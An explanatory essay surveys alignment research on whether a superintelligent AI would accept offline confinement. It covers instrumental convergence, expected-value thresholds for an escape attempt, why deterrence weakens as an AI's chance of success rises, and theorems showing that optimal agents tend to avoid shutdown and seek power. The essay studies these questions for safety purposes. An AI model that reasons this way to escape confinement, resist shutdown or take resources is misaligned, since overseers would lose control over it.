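# Would a superintelligent AI accept confinement to an offline domain?

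## The question and its terms

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about whether a superintelligent AI would accept confinement to an offline domain. Suppose a developer runs a very capable AI on a computer with no network connection. The machine holds a fixed library of data, some software tools and a list of problems. The AI has one standing instruction, which in one version of the case is to keep improving itself and in another is to keep making discoveries. Nobody has told it to care about anything beyond the machine. The question is whether it would have any reason to want to get out.

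One side argues that a superintelligent AI working on a task in an offline domain would still have reason to seek resources outside its confinement. More computing power, data and experiments would help with almost any such task, and nearly all of the world's supply is outside. The other side replies that this depends on the AI's goal, and that a developer could choose a goal that nothing outside would serve.

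In this dispute, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines "intelligence" narrowly, as roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligence is therefore extremely good at achieving its goals. The definition does not specify those goals, and it does not include wisdom, contentment or a desire for freedom.

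### Confinement and domain-limited goals

Confinement is a limit that people place from outside on what an AI can reach, such as withholding a network connection. The offline domain is the restricted set of data, tools and problems that remains within reach. A domain-limited goal is a limit in what the AI wants, because its success depends only on facts inside some domain, such as the positions on a chessboard.

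Confinement and a domain-limited goal can each exist without the other. A chess program on a laptop with an internet connection is not confined, but its goal is domain-limited if it aims only for checkmate on the board. An AI on an isolated computer may be instructed to find out as much as possible about the deep ocean. However strictly engineers confine it, its goal stays the same, and almost everything that goal refers to is outside the computer.

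An AI whose goal is limited to one domain could still find the outside world useful. A chess program whose goal concerns only the board, for example, might choose better moves with a second computer. According to *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a "domesticated" AI would have to care only about a small part of the world and also be unwilling to interfere with the rest in order to improve that part. Much of the disagreement about proposed goal designs is over whether they produce this unwillingness as well as the narrow concern.

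### What "accept" can mean

People use "accept" for three different situations. An AI might stay in its domain because it cannot leave (inability), because it has nothing to gain by leaving (indifference), or because it respects the limit even though it has something to gain by leaving (restraint).

The three can look identical from outside for years, but their behavior could differ if the barrier failed and the AI knew it. An AI that had stayed only because it couldn't leave would now have a way out and a reason to take it. An indifferent AI would carry on as before, since nothing outside would serve its goal. An AI with restraint would also stay, even though extra computing power would help with its task, because it places some value on the limit itself. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, has an everyday comparison that fits this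 last case: someone to whom a particular oak tree is precious will not cut it down for wood, even if they have plenty of uses for wood.

The question in the title concerns indifference and restraint. Inability is a matter for computer security, and knowing whether the AI could leave would not show what it has reason to do. Indifference and restraint are also different aims for a developer. Indifference fails as soon as something outside the domain turns out to help with the AI's goal, perhaps in a way the developer never thought of. Restraint can survive that discovery, but only if the AI's respect for the limit outweighs what it could now gain, which might be a great deal for a superintelligence.

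### Kinds of goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, that an agent tailors everything else it does to its final goals.

The distinction matters because leaving its domain would normally be an instrumental goal for an AI. Arbital illustrates this with air travel. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but they bought it to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, an AI could try to leave its domain without resenting confinement or wishing to be free. It would only need a goal and a correct belief that leaving was the best way to pursue it.

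Goals also differ in whether they have an end. An open-ended goal can always be achieved to a higher degree, so it is never complete. Bostrom gives the examples of an AI that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely and one that maximises the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. A bounded goal has a limit on how much counts, how long it lasts or how hard the agent pursues it. Examples are calculating the first million decimals of pi, or working on a problem until Friday and then stopping. Both instructions in the opening case are open-ended as worded, because there is always a more capable version of the AI to build and something left to find out. A developer could bound either one, for instance by asking only for a particular test score.

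Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Writers on AI risk usually cite it as a warning, since it means a superintelligence need not share human values. But it also supports the possibility that a superintelligence would accept confinement, because if it could care only about paperclips, it could presumably care only about a chessboard. Bostrom adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It does not imply that anyone would find it easy to give a superintelligence the goal they intended.

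### Instrumental convergence

The argument that an AI would want to escape confinement relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. The idea developed over about half a century.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under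 control". Good's argument is about what the machine could do. He gives no reason why it would choose to improve itself unasked, and he makes docility a condition without showing that it would be met.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) supplied a motive in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He starts with a system that chooses whatever actions best serve its goal. Making its own algorithms more efficient would improve its performance from then on, so it has especially strong reason to improve itself. It also has reason to protect its goal, because if the goal changes, its future self will work for something else. It has reason to avoid being switched off, because it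 would then achieve nothing further. And more space, time, matter and energy would help it achieve almost any goal. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Omohundro applied this reasoning even to a chess-playing robot.

In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) also considered a developer who tries to stop an AI from improving itself by denying it access to its own code. He argued that if changing itself really did serve its goals, the AI would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. A barrier is only a problem for an agent that has some use for what lies behind it, and the two sides in the confinement dispute disagree about whether a superintelligent AI would have such a use.

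Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering the subject but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file a tax return to avoid trouble with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He argued more carefully that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would increase the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

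Bostrom attached conditions to several of these instrumental goals. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need to become more intelligent itself. An agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or to turn them into something useful, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. On his account, an agent has the strongest reason to enhance its cognition when its final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Later supporters and critics most often quote the restatement of the thesis in his 2014 book.

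Arbital's entry states the thesis more exactly. A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome according to how well it satisfies the agent's goal. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility, E[U | π]. A class of policies X, such as all policies that involve acquiring more resources, is convergent if the best policy falls inside X for most utility functions. To define "most", the entry considers every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a workable utility function, and sets an arbitrary threshold of 90% of them. The entry relies on intuition about how this count would come out instead of carrying it out, so the formula does not prove the thesis.

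Two of Arbital's caveats bear directly on confinement. Showing that an action would help an AI reach its goal is not enough, because a better option may exist. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but a sensible traveller would buy a $400 ticket instead. In the opening case, an argument for leaving has to show that leaving beats the best plan that involves staying, once the AI has counted the effort and the risk of failure. Showing that the outside world contains useful things is not sufficient.

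The other caveat is that convergence is a default with exceptions. Arbital describes one exception, an agent that assigns negative value to its own impact on the world and can fully satisfy its goals within a bounded region of space and time and with bounded effort. Such an agent would probably take only the resources its task required. But developers would have to build it that way on purpose, and if they got it wrong the default would return. Someone could therefore accept the whole thesis and still hold that a superintelligence would be content to stay confined, because its developers had built an exception. Counting over all possible goals cannot show how likely developers are to succeed, since they do not pick goals at random.

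In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes two uses of the instrumental convergence thesis in arguments about AI risk. The first is to argue that AI systems will seek power, because power is valuable to agents with many different goals. The second is to argue that alignment is difficult, because it is hard to identify useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Thorstad challenges both uses. The claim about useful goals is more relevant here. It is easy to name a goal that gives an AI no reason to leave its box, such as doing nothing, but hard to find one that also leads the AI to do work somebody wants.

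### Why Bostrom does not rely on confinement

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides methods of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Confinement, usually called boxing, is a form of capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, lists it alongside incentives for the AI to cooperate, deliberate restrictions on its abilities or information, and tests that trigger a shutdown if it crosses a boundary. Motivation selection includes writing values or rules into the AI directly and giving it a procedure for working out what people value. It also includes "domesticity", which restricts the range of things the AI wants to affect. A domain-limited goal is a strict form of domesticity.

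Bostrom thinks confinement is useful in the early stages of development, but only as a supplement to motivation selection. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as saying that people cannot expect to keep a superintelligence locked up "forever, or even for a short time". One reason he gives is that the people guarding it are fallible. A confined AI also needs some channel to the outside world, because it would be useless without one. *Nick Bostrom's TED talk on Superintelligence is now online* points out that even a perfectly reliable box would not protect the world from an unsafe AI built by somebody else.

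Shaping motives has weaknesses too, chiefly that developers may get the goal wrong without noticing, which is a reason to use both methods. *Superintelligence 14* suggests that domesticity might combine well with physical containment, since the AI would be trapped and would also not want to escape. If the goal were wrong, the barrier might limit the damage while the developers looked for the mistake.

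## The argument that open-ended goals give reasons to leave

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents in general. Applied to a superintelligent AI in an offline domain, their reasoning comes to five premises:

1. The AI has an open-ended goal.
2. Resources outside the domain would advance that goal.
3. The AI knows this.
4. The AI chooses its actions by how much it expects them to contribute to the goal.
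5. Nothing else the AI values outweighs what it would gain by leaving.

The conclusion is that the AI has a reason to leave.

The first three premises are enough to show that the AI has some reason to leave. Premise 4 connects that reason to the AI's behavior, and premise 5 rules out anything that would defeat the reason. The argument fails if any premise is false, and most proposals for an AI that would stay confined are attempts to make one of them false.

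### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 is false of an AI with a bounded goal. Designers who rely on bounded goals have to check that the goals really are bounded, because an AI that has finished its task may still be able to become more certain that it has finished.

Arbital gives a sufficient condition for premise 2. An agent has a use for every available joule of energy if, for every plan it could follow, some other plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. Very modest goals can meet this condition. Arbital's example is an agent that only wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible. It could always build another fortress around the button, or store more energy for repairs, and so raise the probability that it stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999.

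The premise is false where the AI can do as well inside the domain as anywhere else. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly would not find better moves with a second computer. It might still benefit from a spare power supply if its goal includes continuing to play. To remove the reasons to leave, a developer therefore has to ensure that the AI has no use for either outside computing power or outside protection. Goals that refer only to an abstract domain, such as a mathematical structure, are an attempt to do both.

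Premise 3 requires the AI to have some self-knowledge. As Arbital points out, an AI will not see extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it can achieve more with more computing power. It also has to think of leaving as an option. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes this among the prerequisites for an AI to seek power its developers did not intend it to have.

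Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), describes two ways of failing to consider a plan. Someone sent to fetch coffee does not think of taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea immediately if it came up. A sociopath might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would like the idea if he did. A developer who keeps an AI ignorant of the outside world, or filters the plans it considers, is relying on the AI to miss plans it would like, as the sociopath does. A superintelligence with a scientific library is unlikely to keep missing them. Even ignorance may not be enough, because training can reinforce whatever behavior happened to precede an increase in computing power, whether or not the AI understood the connection.

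Premise 4 is false of an AI that does not plan, or whose plans do not control what it does. Carlsmith notes that a language model might be capable of planning while producing its output by some other process. He also points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to acquire more computing power and use it. Designs for myopic agents, which value only what happens within a short, fixed period, depend on this lack of time.

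The traditional defence of premise 4 comes from economics. Omohundro cites the expected utility theorem, on which an agent must behave as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the same fruit and less money. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but doubts that the threat of exploitation would make every highly optimised agent do so. Even if it did, the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent values, so an AI that assigned very high utility to remaining in its domain would still satisfy it.

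Premise 5 is false of an AI that gives enough weight to something else, such as honesty, the law, its operators' instructions or the limit itself. Carlsmith calls an AI's reluctance to do particular things in pursuit of its goals "inhibition". Some inhibitions are like a phobia that a person would happily lose, while others are like a commitment to honesty that a person would choose to keep. Developers who train an AI to respect its confinement need it to want to keep that inhibition, because the AI might otherwise remove it.

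### The decision to stay or leave

How large would the gain from leaving have to be? Carlsmith compares the AI's best option that involves going against its developers with its best option that does not. Applied to confinement, the comparison needs four quantities. Staying is worth S to the AI. Leaving successfully is worth L, a failed attempt is worth F, and the AI's chance of success is p. An attempt is better than staying when

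pL + (1 − p)F > S.

As long as L is greater than F, this is equivalent to

p > (S − F) / (L − F).

Suppose staying is worth 100 to the AI and a failed attempt to leave is worth 0, perhaps because the operators would delete it. If leaving is worth 1,000, the AI should try when its chance of success is above 10%. If leaving is worth only 105, the threshold is 100/105, or about 95%. If leaving is worth 100 or less, the AI has no reason to try.

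| Situation | S | L | F | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain from leaving | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Small gain from leaving | 100 | 105 | 0 | 95% |
| Large gain, very bad failure | 100 | 1,000 | −900 | 53% |
| Large gain, mild failure | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Large gain, attractive alternative | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an open-ended goal is not enough to make leaving the better choice. The AI could want more computing power without limit and still prefer to stay if the gain were small or the risk high. Leniency also makes trying to leave more attractive. If operators respond to a failed attempt by simply putting the AI back to work, even a 2% chance of success may be worth taking.

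*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* applies the same reasoning to one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith observes that the plan would look less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1% risk that somebody would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. If the AI were already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, perfect certainty would add only a tenth of a percentage point, so a 1% risk of losing the paperclip would clearly be a bad bet.

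S and L are easy to misjudge. L is the value of what the AI would actually get by leaving, taking into account anything lost or destroyed in the process. Carlsmith compares being offered a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with being able to take that kingdom only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that left its domain would enter a world with owners, governments and possibly other powerful AIs, and it would have to keep whatever it acquired for long enough to use it. So p has to be the chance that the AI gets out, acquires something and keeps it that long, which could be much lower than the chance of getting out.

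S is the value of the best plan that involves staying, which for a confined AI might be to ask its operators for more computing power. In a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and lawfully buy an enormous number of them, so the drawbacks of a violent takeover might outweigh the benefits even for an AI that did not share human values. Another commenter objected that Carlsmith's assumption that takeover would be very easy already accounted for these drawbacks. Barnett replied that a takeover could be easy without being rational. His argument is weaker for an AI that is not allowed to own anything or trade with anyone. Operators who want a confined AI to prefer cooperation have to give it something to gain from it.

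### Why deterrence weakens

The inequality can also be written as

p(L − S) > (1 − p)(S − F).

The left side is the gain from success multiplied by its probability, and the right side is the loss from failure multiplied by its probability. Developers who rely on deterrence try to make the right side large. But punishment affects the AI only if it fails, so the right side shrinks as the AI becomes more likely to succeed.

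In the harsh case in the table, staying is worth 100 and failure is worth −900. At a 50% chance of success, leaving has to be worth more than 1,100 before an attempt makes sense. That threshold falls to about 211 at a 90% chance and about 101 at 99.9%. As p approaches 1, the decision depends only on whether L is greater than S.

Better confinement can lower p, and a more capable AI will not necessarily have a higher p if its operators improve their security at the same rate. But the title question is about a superintelligence, and the classic arguments assume that its advantage would be overwhelming. Carlsmith thinks those arguments depend heavily on this assumption. An AI with many easy routes to success can ignore the consequences of failure, and can probably find a route that does not conflict with its inhibitions. Even a slight preference for the result is then enough for it to act. Shulman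 (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that a weaker AI, which could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity, would also have less motive for conflict. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides.

If deterrence fails, developers can still try to raise S. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when developers can easily provide it. According to the proposal, this would make an AI more willing to remain under its developers' control and reduce what it could gain by disempowering them.

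An open-ended goal makes an AI less likely to accept confinement, because satisfying the goal a little leaves just as much to want. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of people destroying chimpanzee habitat. People already have plenty of land, but they can take more without giving up what they have.

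Suppose the operators raise the value of staying from 100 to 500, and the AI would keep the added benefit if it left. The value of leaving then rises from 1,000 to 1,400. If a failed attempt is worth 0, the chance of success needed to justify leaving rises from 10% to about 36%, which would deter an AI with poor chances. But leaving successfully is still worth 900 more than staying, so an AI certain of success would leave anyway. The proposal works better if the AI would lose what its operators had been providing when it left, and could not easily replace it.

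### A reason, a decisive reason and an attempt

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

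In the terms used above, he has a reason to rob the bank but not a decisive one. Once L includes the value he places on not being a bank robber, it is lower than S. His objection therefore applies even when p is 1 and deterrence has no effect, which makes it the most important objection to premise 5.

Thorstad's objection is weaker as a reason to think an AI would stay in its domain than as a reason to think it wouldn't take over the world. He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would pursue power until they had permanently disempowered humanity, which would require extraordinary indifference to other considerations. Using some idle computers without permission is a much smaller wrong, and Thorstad admits to bending his own scruples from time to time. An AI could have scruples strong enough to stop it from disempowering humanity but too weak to keep it in its domain.

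Thorstad thinks that extreme indifference is unlikely in systems that understand human values. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model could recognise the moral constraint, but only weak evidence of how much weight an AI would give that constraint if it could actually advance its task by ignoring it.

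Tarsney allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power even when seeking it would maximise its expected utility, so nobody can be certain that an agent will seek power. But he adds that, without knowing anything about an agent's values, one should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers try to change those odds through training, so the strength of premise 5 depends partly on how reliably training works.

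Even an AI with a decisive reason to leave might not try. It might never think of leaving, or it might begin a plan and then abandon it for another priority. It might also wait if its chances are likely to improve, since staying now keeps open the option of leaving later. Years without an attempt would therefore not show that it lacked a reason. Conversely, an AI with no good reason to leave might try because it overestimated its chances.

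### From research ability to goal-directedness

Developers could avoid this argument by building an AI that does not pursue outcomes at all, provided it could still do the work they wanted. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that this would not be possible for large research projects, such as curing cancer or something on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who commented on Carlsmith's essay) and Jeremy Gillen wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment. As a rough standard, they consider an AI that makes research 30 times faster, which would mean it does about 97% of the work.

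The argument starts with the tasks the AI would be given. Nobody can list the actions that lead to a cure for cancer the way they could list the steps for baking a cake, so the developer can only describe the result, such as removing all of a patient's cancer cells without harming the patient. The project will also run into varied obstacles that nobody foresaw.

From this, Barnett and Gillen infer that an AI that can do such tasks cannot have memorised a response to every obstacle, because there are too many and some are entirely new. It has to work out responses as it goes along, so it needs some way of recognising which actions lead towards the result. They argue that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a result will probably overcome another of a similar sort. They call this behaviour approximately consequentialist, meaning that the AI is well described as choosing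 actions to bring about an outcome.

They give a formal definition that uses mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing tells an observer about another. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the AI has achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. In other words, for an observer who already knows how things turned out, knowing what the AI did adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. A constraint works the other way round. An observer who knows what the AI did and its circumstances at the time can tell whether it kept to the constraint, and learns almost nothing more from the eventual outcome. "Cure this disease" is a goal of the first sort, and "do not use the network" is a constraint.

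The next step is that large research projects require an AI to learn things that were not in its training. Barnett and Gillen point out that scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling for difficult calculations. They expect the AI to direct its own learning, because it would slow to roughly human speed if human supervisors had to understand every problem before deciding what it should learn next.

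They accept that the AI could have constraints as well as goals, and that one of these could be a rule against leaving its domain. But they worry that training based on an AI's behavior does not determine how deeply a constraint is built in. They imagine a chess program, similar to DeepMind's AlphaZero, that has learned a preference for keeping its bishops far apart. The preference guides its search for moves, but its goal is still to win. When it searches more deeply, it finds positions in which moving the bishops together wins, and it moves them together. During training, it might have looked exactly like a program that valued keeping its bishops apart for its own sake. Likewise, an AI that stayed in its domain throughout training could have learned to value the limit itself, or only to avoid plans that cross it until it had thought hard enough to see their advantages.

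This is a good argument for something close to premise 4. An AI that gave up or repeated a memorised routine at each new obstacle could not complete a project that took people years. The argument supports premise 1 less strongly. Someone determined to cure a disease may be satisfied once the cure works, and Barnett and Gillen's definition of a consequentialist goal fits bounded goals as well as open-ended ones. So their argument does not by itself show that a capable research AI would always want more. A confined AI would still have a reason to leave if its project needed something that the domain lacked.

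The argument also applies only to work that cannot be broken down into easier pieces. Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI could be safe and useful for jobs such as writing relatively simple code, but think such an AI would lack the skills to speed up research dramatically. Carlsmith is more optimistic. He expects people could get a large amount of useful intellectual work from AI systems that do not plan coherently, care about real-world outcomes or look far ahead, and he suggests that splitting an agent's work among more specialised parts might make it safer.

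## What theorems about power-seeking show

Arbital's argument for instrumental convergence relied on intuition about how many possible goals would favour the same strategies. Some researchers have tried to replace the intuition with proof. They precisely define a simple world and what it means to act optimally in it, then work out which actions are optimal for which goals. Philosophers who criticise these theorems mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that it reveals much about an AI trained for a purpose.

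### Resources in a region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the universe as a set of regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. More resources make more actions available, and some actions produce resources that the agent can use in other regions. The agent has a separate utility function for each region, and it picks the plan with the highest total utility at the end.

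Dividing the world into the offline domain and everything outside it is enough to analyze confinement. An AI whose goal is limited to the domain is indifferent to what happens outside it, because nothing there changes its utility.

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan within one region that produces new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. Suppose a cheap lunch outside the AI's domain would supply what the AI needs to achieve something worth more than the best result it can achieve in its domain without outside resources. Then every optimal plan takes resources from outside.

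Another theorem covers an AI that cares about the outside world to some extent. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of the outside world can make to its utility, and let b be the value of what it could achieve in its domain with outside resources. Every optimal plan still takes those resources if

b > u + Δ.

Suppose the AI can achieve 100 with the domain's resources and 130 with outside hardware. If Δ is 20, it will take the hardware. If Δ is 50, the theorem no longer applies, and the AI might or might not take it. Restraint therefore has to outweigh the gain, as premise 5 of the argument for leaving implies.

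Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, each of which is a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives one region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it still burns the bits there or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains.

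This suggests that a narrow goal is not enough to keep an AI in its domain. An agent that is indifferent to a region outside that domain is willing to strip it of resources, because it has nothing there to lose. The region would be protected if the agent had no use for those resources.

The model leaves out much of what makes leaving difficult. Its agent always knows what its actions will do, so it never risks a failed attempt. The model also has no barrier between regions, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain how to add one. They suggest modelling space travel by giving the agent no effective actions in a distant region until it has spent the resources needed to get there. Confinement could be modelled the same way. An AI without enough resources inside its domain to get out would stay, but only because it was unable to leave.

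In his earlier paper on these theorems, Thorstad objects that the agent's designers presumably choose the weights, and could give a high weight to the region where people live. This is a better reply to fears about human survival than to the argument about confinement, because an agent in the Bit Universe reshapes a region to which it gives a high weight. An AI would stay in its domain only if its utility were highest when it left the outside world as it was. The general model allows such a utility function, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent with strong enough reasons of this kind would hold back. Their theorems do not address how hard it would be to build such an agent.

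### Counting the goals that favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start with an environment and ask how many of an agent's possible goals would make a given action optimal.

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by rewarding them. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. An action takes the agent from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the greatest total reward after discounting.

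In a toy case, a patient AI can either stay in its domain and choose between two final outcomes, or leave and choose among eight others. It will remain in whichever outcome it chooses, so only the value of that outcome matters. An observer who knows nothing about the AI's goal might treat the ten values as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and eight of the ten require leaving, so leaving is optimal with probability 80%.

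The theorem holds even if the values are not independent. Each of the two inside outcomes can be paired with a different outside outcome. If an assignment of values makes staying better, swapping the values within each pair moves the highest value outside, which makes leaving better. Using the same pairs throughout gives every assignment that favours staying its own partner that favours leaving, so at least as many assignments favour leaving as staying.

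This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action. They consider every way of rearranging a reward function's values among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second. In the toy case, ten different values can be assigned to ten outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, and 2,903,040 of these favour leaving.

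The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which models often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. Staying switched on keeps many other states within reach, so for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid being shut down.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value an agent could obtain from there, over a range of possible goals:

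POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the total discounted reward from an optimal policy starting in state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over goals, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If values in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a very patient AI has a power of 2/3 after staying, which is the average value of the best of two outcomes, and 8/9 after leaving, which is the average value of the best of eight.

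More power does not always make an action optimal for more goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path keeps three endpoints available and another keeps two of them. The path with more options has a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the other, but it is optimal for only a third of goals and a detour for the rest. Leaving its domain would similarly be a detour for an AI that could already get what it wanted there.

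The results also depend on patience. An agent with γ equal to 0 cares only about the next state. If staying and leaving each led to one next state, and the rewards were independent draws, the agent would be equally likely to prefer either, no matter how many outcomes each could lead to later.

Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas AI systems that learn are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their environment. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the goals an AI might have are not all equally likely. They still expect their main conclusions to generalise.

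### When only the domain matters

The ten outcomes could differ in what the AI achieves in its domain, in what happens outside, or in both. Suppose the AI has time to prove only one of two conjectures, A or B. If it stays, there are two possible outcomes, because it proves A or B and the outside world carries on as before. If it leaves, there are eight, because it still proves A or B and also brings about one of four new arrangements of the outside world.

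Now suppose the AI cares only about which conjecture it proves. The ten outcomes then have only two distinct values, and the AI can achieve either one inside. Staying is always as good as leaving, so the preference for leaving disappears. If leaving takes any effort or carries any risk, the AI has reason to stay.

The theorem still holds in this case. Suppose a proof of A is worth 1 and a proof of B is worth 0, so that five outcomes are worth 1 and five are worth 0. There are 252 ways to assign those values to the ten outcomes. In 56 of them, both inside outcomes are worth 0, so leaving is better. In the other 196, at least one inside outcome and at least one outside outcome are worth 1, so the AI does equally well either way. No arrangement makes staying better. But only 2 of the 252 depend solely on which conjecture the AI proves, and leaving has no advantage in either. The 56 that favour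 leaving all involve caring about the outside world, which developers of a confined AI would be trying to avoid.

Drawing each outcome's value independently from a continuous distribution excludes domain-limited goals, because such goals give some outcomes exactly the same value, and the probability of that is zero. The 80% figure is therefore not evidence that developers would fail to produce such a goal.

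The AI can again prefer to leave without any change in what it cares about. Suppose outside hardware would allow it to prove a harder conjecture, C, instead of A or B. If the values of the three proofs are independent draws, C is the most valuable a third of the time, and then the AI has reason to leave. If it wants to prove as many conjectures as possible, and more hardware always means more proofs, it has reason to leave every time, unless the drawbacks are too great. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model this last case.

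### What random desires would predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility and whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Gallow concludes that nobody should think Sia is more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival, intelligence or resources.

Gallow does find three biases. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its present desires, and actions that allow more choices later. These are weak tendencies. When Sia has n actions to choose from, he counts an action as favoured if its probability is higher than 1/n, even if Sia will probably choose something else.

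The bias against chance is the least obvious. The value to Sia of an action with a predictable result is the value of that result. If an action has many possible results, its value is an average of theirs, which is rarely extreme. A predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst.

The toy case gives 80% rather than even odds because the toy AI gets to choose again after it leaves, which illustrates Gallow's bias towards more choices later. He stresses that this differs from a bias towards survival, resources or power, although a single action may serve several of them. Leaving an offline domain would probably open up more choices, but it would also leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that the bias towards more choices can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance,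 and that he had no idea which would be stronger in a case another commenter had raised.

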